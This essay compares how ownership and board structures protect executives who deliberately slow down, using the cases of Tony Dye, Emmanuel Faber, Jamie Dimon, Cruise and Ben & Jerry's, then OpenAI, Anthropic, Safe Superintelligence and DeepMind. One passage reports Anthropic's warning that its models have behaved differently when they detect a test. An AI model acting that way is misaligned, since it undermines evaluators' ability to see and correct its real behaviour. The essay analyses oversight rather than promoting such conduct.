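Results at Dye's firm, Phillips & Drew, recovered almost at once. It had ranked last over the year to February, but in March it rose to first of 40 pooled pension funds, returning 5.6% that month, according to Professional Adviser's *Phillips & Drew tops HSBC pooled survey*. In the year to March 2001, its main fund gained 5.2% while the average rival lost 10.3%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *UK Pension Funds at 20 Year Lows*. UBS didn't bring Dye back, and within three years it had dropped both the Phillips & Drew name and the firm's extreme style of investing.

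Replacing the leaders did not stop clients from leaving, either. Gary Brinson, who had also kept his American clients out of the boom, retired in the same month as Dye and said it was his own choice. Many of his pension clients had stayed through the bad years because of him. By the end of 2000 they had withdrawn $12.8 billion, almost half the value of the portfolios concerned, and so missed much of the recovery.

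Dye's record was a little worse than his reputation as a prophet whom his employer dismissed days too early. The FTSE 100 was near 4,000 when he began his warnings, about 6,400 when he left and about 3,300 at its low in March 2003. A client who sold at 4,000 and bought back at that low would have paid almost a fifth less, but would have waited nearly eight years. Former colleagues told Marshall that Dye had turned pessimistic too soon and would not change his mind when the market went against him. He had been wrong about the timing for four years, and in 1999 UBS had no way of knowing that the market would soon turn.

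Even so, Dye is probably the best example in any of these industries of a leader who lost his job through deliberate restraint. He chose not to buy technology shares, and his returns lagged as a direct result. UBS seems to have minded the lag and the lost clients rather than the caution itself, but that did not protect him. Like Demis Hassabis at DeepMind, he was a hired manager at a subsidiary, and he had no votes he could use to resist. His reputation did delay his departure, which came about three and a half years after his firm ranked last in 1996.

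### Emmanuel Faber and Danone's legal mission

Emmanuel Faber became chief executive of Danone, the French maker of yoghurt and bottled water, in 2014 and chairman in 2017. At the annual meeting in June 2020, shareholders voted by more than 99% to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status similar to that of a public benefit corporation. Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020) explains that the company added a purpose and social and environmental goals to its articles of association and set up an independent ten-member committee to oversee progress. Faber told shareholders that they had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

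Less than five months later, the activist hedge fund Bluebell Capital Partners wrote to Danone's lead independent director asking for a new chief executive. In the letter, quoted by Food Dive, Bluebell put Danone's total shareholder return since Faber took over in 2014 at 21%, against 56% for an index of European food and drink companies, 97% for Nestlé and 101% for Unilever. Danone had also missed the targets it set in 2017 for sales growth of 4% to 5% and an operating margin of 16% by 2020, according to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021).

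A second investor, the American fund manager Artisan Partners, had built a stake of just over 3%. In February 2021 it complained in a public letter that the shares had underperformed over one, three, five and ten years, as quoted in DairyReporter's *Shareholders go public with letter calling for changes at Danone* (2021). Artisan acknowledged that Faber had made Danone more sustainable. Two weeks later, in *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy*, O'Keefe and Samra (2021) asked the board why it still supported managers who had "driven Danone to disrepair". They didn't mention the legal mission in their letter. They wanted a chief executive with consumer goods experience and a record of success.

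On March 1, the board offered a compromise in which Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. Artisan replied two days later that a new chief executive would only carry out Faber's strategy, and that no first-rate candidate would take the job on those terms (Artisan Partners' *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy* (2021)). On March 14, the board removed him from both posts. Institutional Investor's *Inside Artisan’s Battle With Danone and What Critics Got Wrong* reported that 10 of the 15 directors voted against him.

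The two funds together owned less than 6% of Danone, so they couldn't have forced Faber out without the directors, who were already quarrelling. According to a Reuters report in the trade magazine ESM, people familiar with the company said Faber's sometimes rigid style had cost him allies. His finance chief had clashed with him over strategy and quit in October 2020, though she stayed on the board. One of Bluebell's founders said rumours of discord among the directors had helped attract the fund.

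The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive* argues that the mission cost Faber his job, and quotes Bluebell's complaint that Danone under Faber "did not manage to strike the right balance between shareholder value creation and sustainability". Faber told a French parliamentary committee that it was "false" to blame the company's performance for his removal. According to Wynne-Jones (2021), he blamed a dysfunctional board rather than opposition to the mission, and said that some members had used the activists for their own purposes.

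Poor results and a divided board explain the dismissal better than the mission does. Danone's shares had lagged for years before it adopted the new status, which shareholders approved almost unanimously nine months before Faber's dismissal. In the main dispute over strategy, it was Faber who wanted to cut up to 2,000 jobs and save €1 billion, through a reorganisation called Local First. Artisan asked the board to delay or cancel the plan until a new chief executive could review it. If Danone had matched Unilever's 101% return, Faber would very likely have kept his job, even with the mission. The mission may still have hurt him slightly, because it gave critics an easy explanation for the lagging shares. INSEAD's case study *Emmanuel Faber at Danone* (2022) includes among its lessons the use of sustainability as a "smokescreen for poor performance".

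The board reaffirmed Danone's "unique model of a purpose-driven company" in the statement that announced Faber's exit (Danone (2021)), and the company still has the legal status. Pioneers Post argued in *How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone’s mission* (2021) that the status would make it difficult for his successors to change course. In April 2026, shareholders gave another term to Gilles Schnepp, the chairman whom Artisan had suggested in Faber's place (Danone (2026)). So a legal purpose can survive a change of chief executive without protecting the one who introduced it. This is less reassuring for an AI company, because a new chief executive could keep a charter's words about safety and still start the next training run months earlier than the old one would have.

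### Jamie Dimon before the financial crisis

Jamie Dimon, who became chief executive of JPMorgan Chase at the end of 2005, is the usual example of a leader who stepped back from a boom and kept his job. In late 2006 he told colleagues to reduce the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). JPMorgan sold most of the subprime loans it had made that year. It also stayed out of much of the business of repackaging such loans into complex securities, giving up fees that its rivals were earning.

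JPMorgan pulled back less than the popular account suggests. At the end of 2007 it still held about $95 billion of home equity loans, many of which later went bad. It also kept making some subprime loans, and it lost more than $1 billion that year on loans for corporate buyouts. Dimon was more like an AI executive who withholds one risky product and keeps scaling, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, than one who stops training for a year.

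Dimon also didn't have to keep his job through a period when the bank was visibly falling behind. JPMorgan's profit rose from $14.4 billion in 2006 to a record $15.4 billion in 2007, because the bank had many other ways to make money. An unhappy shareholder would have struggled to find the cost of his caution in those figures. The mortgage market began to collapse within a year of his warning, whereas Dye had waited more than four years to be proved right.

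The bank chiefs who lost their jobs had kept pace with their rivals. Charles Prince of Citigroup said in July 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing while the music played, and he resigned that November, a week after Stanley O'Neal left Merrill Lynch. Their exits are consistent with the finding that boards only partly excuse chief executives for industry-wide losses. JPMorgan's profit fell to $5.6 billion in 2008, but by then Dimon had bought two failing rivals, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and he was still running the bank more than 15 years later. His case is good evidence that a board will tolerate restraint that costs little and pays off quickly, but it provides little evidence about restraint that is expensive and slow to pay off.

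### Cruise: the accident came before the pause

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, stopped all its driverless cars in October 2023, and its chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned less than four weeks later. The order of events suggests that he was not pushed out for being cautious.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise's staff described the accident to regulators, they did not make the dragging clear. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise halted the rest of its fleet two days later. A law firm that Cruise hired to conduct a review later blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial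 attitude to regulators.

Vogt had been expanding quickly into new cities until the accident. He lost his job after failures of safety and disclosure, which also caused the halt. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 also followed accidents. If Altman had left that autumn, the accidents and how candidly the company had disclosed them would have been at least as plausible a cause as the pauses.

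The Cruise case is some evidence that chief executives can also lose their jobs for moving too fast. But this happens only if there is an accident, and usually only if people can trace the accident to the company.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a mission board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission and could choose its own members. Unilever would control finances and operations, and would appoint the chief executive after consulting that board.

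The arrangement worked fairly well until Unilever and Ben & Jerry's wanted opposite things. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, and the parties settled without undoing the sale.

In March 2025, Ben & Jerry's independent board told a court that Unilever had decided to remove the brand's chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to its social mission, and had not consulted the board as their agreement required. Unilever said it was disappointed that the board had made a confidential career conversation public. The board made its claim about motive as a party to a lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons. But Stever did leave, and Unilever's ice-cream business, not the independent board,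 chose his successor.

The dispute was over political speech rather than safety or pace. The independent board could object, sue and attract publicity, but the parent held the shares, paid the staff and appointed the person who ran the company. A safety board inside a technology company would be in a similar position if it could only advise on who leads the laboratory.

### Lags, vindication and votes at AI companies

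Dye's clients received a league table every quarter, but customers of AI companies can compare new models within days of release, and many can switch supplier more easily than a pension fund can. An AI chief who falls behind by choice should therefore expect less time than the three and a half years Dye had. A company that starts ahead has more room, because it can use up its lead before it falls behind. Google, like JPMorgan, also has profits from other businesses that can hide a lag.

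AI executives who hold back have less hope of vindication than Dye did. He could expect the market to settle the argument eventually, though he misjudged how long his employer would wait. When technology shares crashed, the funds that owned them lost money and Phillips & Drew's did not, so the crash both proved him right and moved his firm to the top of the table. A moderate accident at a careless AI laboratory might do the same for a careful one, but a catastrophe would hurt the careful company along with everyone else, and a ban that followed would probably cover both. Without an accident, people may never learn who was right.

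None of these five executives controlled the votes that decided his future. Dye, Vogt and Stever ran parts of larger companies, and Faber and Dimon answered to boards they could not replace. Their experience is most relevant to whoever leads an AI laboratory inside a parent company, and fairly relevant to Altman. It is a weaker guide to Amodei, because all of Anthropic's ordinary shareholders together could not outvote him. But Dye's position became impossible because clients left, and Anthropic's customers could also stop paying for an older model, however many votes Amodei holds.

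## Which ownership and board structures protect restraint

Tony Dye lost his job for holding back, partly because nothing in his firm's structure protected him. AI companies have tried several structures that might protect a leader in his position. The table lists the cases that show how these structures work under pressure, including some in which nobody chose to slow down.

| Case | What happened to the pace | Alone or together | Who could remove the leader | How investors reacted | Who left |
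|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot, 2021–22 | Google held back a release, partly to protect its reputation | Alone | Alphabet's board; founders had most votes | No known protest at the time | Two engineers who wanted to release it |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | No deliberate slowing; the board distrusted Altman | Neither | Nonprofit board | Campaigned for Altman's return | Altman for five days, then three directors |
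| Stability AI, 2023–24 | No slowing; money was running out | Neither | Mostaque said he had most votes | Coatue demanded his resignation | Mostaque |
| Apple, 2025–26 | Siri was late because it did not work | Neither | Cook, for the head of AI; the board, for Cook | Analysts called for Cook to go | Giannandrea; Cook became executive chairman |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Restricted access to Mythos Preview | Alone | A board with a majority chosen by the trust | Valuation rose to $965 billion | Nobody over this |
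| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Gemini was late because it trailed rivals | Neither | Pichai | Alphabet's shares fell 4–5% | Hassabis became chair; Dean left |
| Joint call, September 2026 | Four leaders asked for a slower pace | Together | Differed by company | Chip makers fell; some chip buyers rose | Nobody over this |
| OpenAI, summer and autumn 2026 | Training pauses and a cancelled release | Alone | A board chosen by the nonprofit | No public objection | A safety report leader who wanted more caution |
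| Anthropic, November 2026 | Postponed pretraining by six weeks | Alone | The board; founders had half the general vote | Shares rose 15.9% that day | Nobody over this |

No chief executive in the table lost their job for deliberately slowing development. But the deliberate delays of 2026 cost the companies' owners little money, because OpenAI and Anthropic were at or near the front of the field, their training delays lasted only weeks, and both had another strong model to sell in the meantime.

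Legal power over the leader's job did not always determine who kept it. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Mostaque said he had enough votes to stay at Stability, but he left anyway. In both cases, other people controlled resources the company could not do without, namely staff and computing power at OpenAI and cash at Stability.

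Staff who share a leader's worries protect that leader in a way no charter can. The cases also differ in which employees were unhappy. Two engineers left Google because it was too cautious, whereas the people who resigned in protest from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 wanted more caution.

### Four questions for each structure

A structure might protect a cautious chief executive from shareholders but fail to restrain a reckless one, or it might work only until the company runs out of money. The next table summarizes six structures, some of which a company can combine.

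| Structure | Can shareholders remove the chief? | Can anyone stop a chief who wants to speed up? | Does it hold if staff or funders leave? | Does it outlast the founders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | No, though they can remove some directors | Yes, the nonprofit and its safety committee | It did not in 2023 | Yes |
| Public benefit status alone | Yes, through the board | Only the board | It makes little difference | Yes, unless the company drops it |
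| Independent trust (Anthropic) | Not without the trust's directors | Yes, those directors | Only while the cash lasts | Yes |
| Founder votes (Meta, Alphabet) | Not without the founders | Only the founders | Only while the cash lasts | Usually not |
| Patient private funders (Safe Superintelligence) | Depends on unpublished terms | Perhaps the funders | No | Probably not |
| Unit of a larger firm (Google DeepMind) | Not directly, but the parent can | The parent | Yes, while the parent pays | Only if the parent wants it to |

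### Nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, but other shareholders have some power to remove them. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove a third of the directors within 12 months. At the stakes agreed in October 2025, Microsoft had about 36% of those shares, so the other holders could not reach two-thirds without it. The Foundation could then fill the empty seats, so shareholders could embarrass a board that backed a cautious chief executive but could not take it over.

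The nonprofit can also stop a chief executive who goes too fast, because its safety committee can halt a release. The main doubt is whether it would, since the two boards overlap heavily. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has taken some steps to keep the roles apart. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

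The Foundation can outlast everyone who now works at OpenAI, but its directors will change. Fried and Reiter expect little conflict with investors in the near future, since OpenAI presumably chose the present directors to behave differently from those of 2023, but they think the risk will grow with time. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's settled its disputes with Unilever privately for about 20 years before the two quarreled publicly in 2021.

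The agreement behind OpenAI's structure could change too. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general to modify it (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

### Why public benefit status permits restraint without requiring it

Suppose delaying a model would cost $5 billion and might prevent a serious accident. Directors of a public benefit corporation can approve or refuse the delay, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

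Simmerman and colleagues explain that Delaware's Court of Chancery, in its July 2026 decision, read the last condition as ruling out only corporate waste. Waste means, roughly, giving away the company's assets for nothing worthwhile, and neither a safety delay nor a prompt release comes close to that. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that directors of these companies "can and must balance" the different interests. The law requires this balancing but does not prescribe the outcome.

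The decision may protect directors less than it appears, because the shareholders mainly complained about the price the directors obtained and did not challenge how they balanced all the interests. A shareholder who could show that directors never considered the cost of a long pause might have a stronger case.

Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a safety delay too, because an accident would hurt shareholders. Public benefit status matters more when restraint clearly costs shareholders money, especially when someone offers to buy the company. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, but directors of a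 public benefit corporation could have refused.

This reduces the risk that a rich buyer will acquire the company and replace a cautious AI executive with someone who would move faster. But the same shareholders still elect the board, and they can choose directors who want to speed up.

OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions goes further than the general law. Directors can't refuse a delay just because it would lose revenue, but they can still refuse one on the grounds that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. Directors who want to keep going will therefore rarely lack a permitted reason.

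### An independent trust

Anthropic's trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, also depends on what its trustees know. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, write that trustees can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can sometimes refuse, for instance to keep customers' information confidential. According to loops, the company must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning only informs the trustees, who must act through the directors they have chosen if they object.

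Fried and Reiter thought the trust's most important feature was its "kill switch", their term for the power of a large majority of shareholders to override it. They expected investors to use this power only against trustees who behaved unreasonably. In a real emergency, investors would probably support caution or fear public anger if they opposed it.

That analysis came out in May 2026, before Anthropic gave its founders half of the general vote. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. If he is right, that power is no longer mainly in investors' hands. This would help Amodei if he wanted to slow down, because outside investors could not overrule trustees who supported him. It would also make him harder to stop if he wanted to speed up, because the founders and employees could overrule trustees who tried.

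Unlike the founders' share, the trust's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg points out, so the trust can outlast the founders.

### Founder votes and a one-way brake

Founders who control the votes can ignore pressure from shareholders to go faster, but also pressure from directors, staff and the public to go slower. Sergey Brin's votes at Alphabet protect him in much the same way as Amodei's do at Anthropic, and Brin used his influence to push DeepMind to speed up.

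The stronger a board is, the more the outcome depends on what its members want. Suppose seven of ten founders would race ahead in a dangerous situation and three would slow down. Voting control protects all ten from dismissal. A strong independent board that wants caution, and judges its chief executive correctly 80% of the time, would dismiss between five and six of the seven racers. It would also have almost an even chance of dismissing at least one of the three cautious founders by mistake. An equally accurate board that wants speed would dismiss two or three of the cautious founders and keep most of the racers.

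A company can partly escape this trade-off by giving someone the power to veto a model but not to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model but cannot order its release, so it can restrain a reckless chief executive without threatening a cautious one. Anthropic's trust lacks that kind of power because it acts mainly by choosing directors.

In theory, restraint would be best protected at a company with both a secure chief executive and an independent committee with this one-way power. Anthropic has such a chief executive, and OpenAI has such a committee. The combination would still fail if both preferred speed, and a committee that can halt only releases would act too late if the danger arose during training. Fried and Reiter describe OpenAI's committee as able to block any action that relates to safety and security, which might cover training too. No report shows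 that the committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

### Safe Superintelligence and patient funders

A company can also try to avoid pressure by choosing investors who will wait. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

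A company with no product on sale has no quarterly revenue target to miss and no customers to lose to a newer model. Safe Superintelligence's founders promised to hold back products, but they planned to improve capabilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company that releases nothing is being careful, advancing quickly in private or failing to make progress.

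The terms of the investment are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors could replace Sutskever. The investors agreed to wait for a product, but they did not agree to accept a decision that it was too dangerous to build, and no such decision has tested their patience. If Sutskever stopped the research for safety reasons, they would have no other business to fall back on, and he might need more money from them within a few years. The $3 billion is about one three-hundredth of Anthropic's computing commitments.

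The company survived the loss of a founder. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Sutskever would probably be much harder to replace, since investors paid $3 billion largely for his judgment.

A company with no investors would not face pressure from impatient ones. Fried and Reiter cite Bosch (engineering), Mozilla (browsers) and Patagonia (clothing) as businesses that a mission-driven body controls without outside investors. But none of them has to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. A frontier AI company could adopt this structure only if a government, a philanthropist or a very profitable parent paid for everything.

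### A unit of a larger firm

Google DeepMind has a profitable parent. Alphabet's search revenue could support the laboratory through a slow year that would frighten an independent company's investors. But Pichai can change the laboratory's leader and pace whenever he likes, so its restraint lasts only as long as Alphabet approves of it.

A legally independent board might help, but the Ben & Jerry's case suggests that control over a name and a mission is not enough. Unilever arranged for the Israeli sales that the board opposed to continue. Similarly, a parent company that owned a laboratory's computers and trained models could move frontier development to another unit. An independent safety board would need control over those assets as well as over who led the laboratory.

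### Does tolerance for failure encourage restraint?

The economist Gustavo Manso showed in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) why a company that wants new ideas may need to tolerate early failure. In his model, a manager can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one that will probably do worse at first. The manager learns from trying the new method, and can keep it if it works or return to the familiar one if it fails.

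Suppose the familiar method succeeds in 60% of years. There is a 45% chance that the new method works every year and a 55% chance that it never works. Over two years, the familiar method gives 1.2 successes on average. Trying the new method first, and switching back if it fails, gives 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23, so the company should prefer it.

If the board dismisses any manager who fails in the first year, a manager can expect 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 successes from the familiar method but only 0.90 from the new one. A manager who wants as many successes as possible will therefore choose the familiar method, even though it is worse for the company. Manso concluded that good contracts for innovation tolerate or even reward early failure, reward later success, and give managers some job security.

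Slowing frontier development makes short-term results worse, and a chief executive who expects to be fired for a bad year will avoid it. Job security should make slowing easier for an executive who already wants to slow.

The later reward in Manso's model is hard to apply to restraint. It depends on everyone eventually seeing that a good new method works, and a chief executive who prevents a catastrophe has no comparable result to show. A slowdown would still reduce long-term pay if rivals used the time to win customers.

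Tolerance for failure can also encourage the opposite of restraint. At an AI company, a secure executive would be freer to try a new but risky way of automating research. Manso's model also assumes that the company's owners want exploration. Owners who do not want caution have no reason to write a contract that rewards it.

His argument fits a short pause with a definite test at the end much better than a long halt. Suppose a company delays training for six weeks to find out whether a new monitoring system catches dangerous behaviour. The board can then see whether the system works. Even if it fails, the delay has produced knowledge, and directors can judge the chief executive on that instead of on a prevented accident, which nobody can observe.

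### What legal scholars doubt

Most sceptics think that directors with a mission will do too little. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Frazier (2026) interviewed in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, made this case after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, writing that because AI companies need such large sums from investors, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that directors favour shareholders when interests conflict, because shareholders appoint them and the share price often affects their pay. Tallarita has also pointed out that the state officials who are supposed to enforce a nonprofit's duties are busy and understaffed.

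Fried and Reiter cite several others who expect the same result for different reasons. Gad Weiss notes that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to override safety concerns, and that a founder the company cannot do without can override them too. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission.

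Anthropic's history partly supports these arguments. It gave up its pause commitment in the same month it raised $30 billion, with another round to come. However, it postponed pretraining in November, just after selling shares, when it had more cash than it could quickly spend. Tallarita's argument is strong for a company about to raise money but much weaker for one that can wait. Employees also vary more than the *Harvard Law Review* note implies. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale at stake when they demanded Altman's return in 2023, but in July 2026 over a thousand people at the leading companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow down, even though slowing down could have lowered the value of their shares.

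Fried and Reiter accept that directors with a mission may do too little, but think they may also do too much. Such directors answer to nobody, and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they argue, the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during its dispute with the Ben & Jerry's directors, and the sales they opposed became permanent. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

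Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and one of them worked for two decades. The OpenAI case also fits the argument less well than Fried and Reiter suggest. They think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because of safety, but the directors and WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. If so, the case shows the danger of a badly prepared dismissal more than that of excessive caution. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though that does not make the argument wrong.

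Fried and Reiter's warning is still useful to directors who want to support a cautious chief executive. If a long pause drives the researchers to a faster company, the directors may lose both the money and the mission. Fried and Reiter add that protection at one or two companies will do society little good if unprotected rivals take whatever those companies give up. They are largely right about permanent limits, but a company that is well ahead can delay for a while before a rival catches up.

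Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) accepts that Anthropic's directors could comfortably withstand a falling share price, but he doubts that they will know when to act. From Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders at failing companies knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that it does not monitor all their uses, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

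This matters to a cautious chief executive as well as to directors who want to restrain a reckless one. An executive who wants a long delay will need specific evidence to convince trustees once the cost reaches billions. The outside evaluators Anthropic has given access could supply that evidence, provided the trustees hear from them directly.

Gadinis also sees reason for some optimism, because Anthropic mostly sells to businesses such as banks, insurers and drug makers, which want a supplier they can trust. Restraint that prevents embarrassing failures may therefore pay for itself. The founders also told investors in their prospectus letter that the company had withheld its most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Investors who bought shares after reading that can't easily claim they weren't warned. But customers reward safety they can see, and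 they may not pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would affect everyone.

### Protections that companies or governments could add

**Severance pay** makes dismissal less frightening. Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment (2013) in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. The threat of dismissal for poor early results discouraged them from exploring, and a payment for those who were dismissed reduced the effect. A hired executive who depends on a salary might respond similarly, but a billionaire founder would not. Severance pay also does nothing to keep a cautious person in charge, because a board that thought a delay was costing billions would gladly pay a few hundred million dollars to end it.

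A board's promise to publish its reasons for dismissing a leader might do more to protect restraint, especially if it covered the year after a safety delay. Directors could still dismiss the leader, but they would have to defend the decision to staff, regulators and customers. The published reasons would also make it much easier to find out whether boards dismiss leaders for caution.

**Pay that does not depend on growth** would remove another reason to hurry. A bonus for launching a model by December gives an executive a personal reason to dismiss a safety problem in November. But founders' bonuses matter little compared with their shares. Each Anthropic co-founder held about $20 billion in shares at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost each of them $2 billion, or $400 million counting only the 20% they have not pledged to give away. Changing how the company pays its researchers may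 matter more, since they can block a slowdown by leaving. Shares they cannot sell for many years would make researchers care less about next month's price but would still tie their wealth to the company's growth.

**Published stopping rules** help a board tell restraint from failure. If a company announces in January that it will stop training whenever a model passes a certain test before adequate safeguards are in place, a pause in June looks like following the rule. The chief executive doesn't have to ask directors to trust a private judgment made after the product was late. The rules also restrain a chief executive who would rather continue.

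A company can easily change its own rule. Anthropic had to consult the trust before weakening its pause commitment, but it did not need the trustees' approval. A rule would be harder to drop as soon as it became expensive if the company needed that approval and had to give several months' public notice. Outside evaluators would also have to check whether a model had passed the threshold for a pause. Even then, a rule written too early could require pauses for harmless models and lose support before anyone developed a dangerous one.

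**Agreements among companies** address the fear of being the only one to slow down. If every leading company delays by three months, none falls behind the others, and directors who compare their chief executive with rivals have no new reason to complain. But each company would gain by secretly continuing, so the agreement needs inspections that cover training as well as releases. Competition law might forbid such an agreement without the kind of waiver Amodei requested. The agreement also would not bind a company that refused to sign, and the pressure to abandon it would grow as that company caught up.

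Legal duties that bind all rivals would best protect a cautious chief executive. Shareholders cannot reasonably blame an executive for obeying the law, and removing that executive would not shorten the delay. The law can also punish a company that cheats, which a voluntary agreement often cannot. Amodei's proposed speed limits and Hassabis's proposed testing body would both work this way if they became compulsory.

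Such laws also have weaknesses. Companies would lobby over where to set the limit, officials might set it too high or too low, and an American law would not directly slow a laboratory in China. A common limit would also not protect an executive who thought the legal pace was still too dangerous and wanted to go slower, because competitors would not have to do the same.
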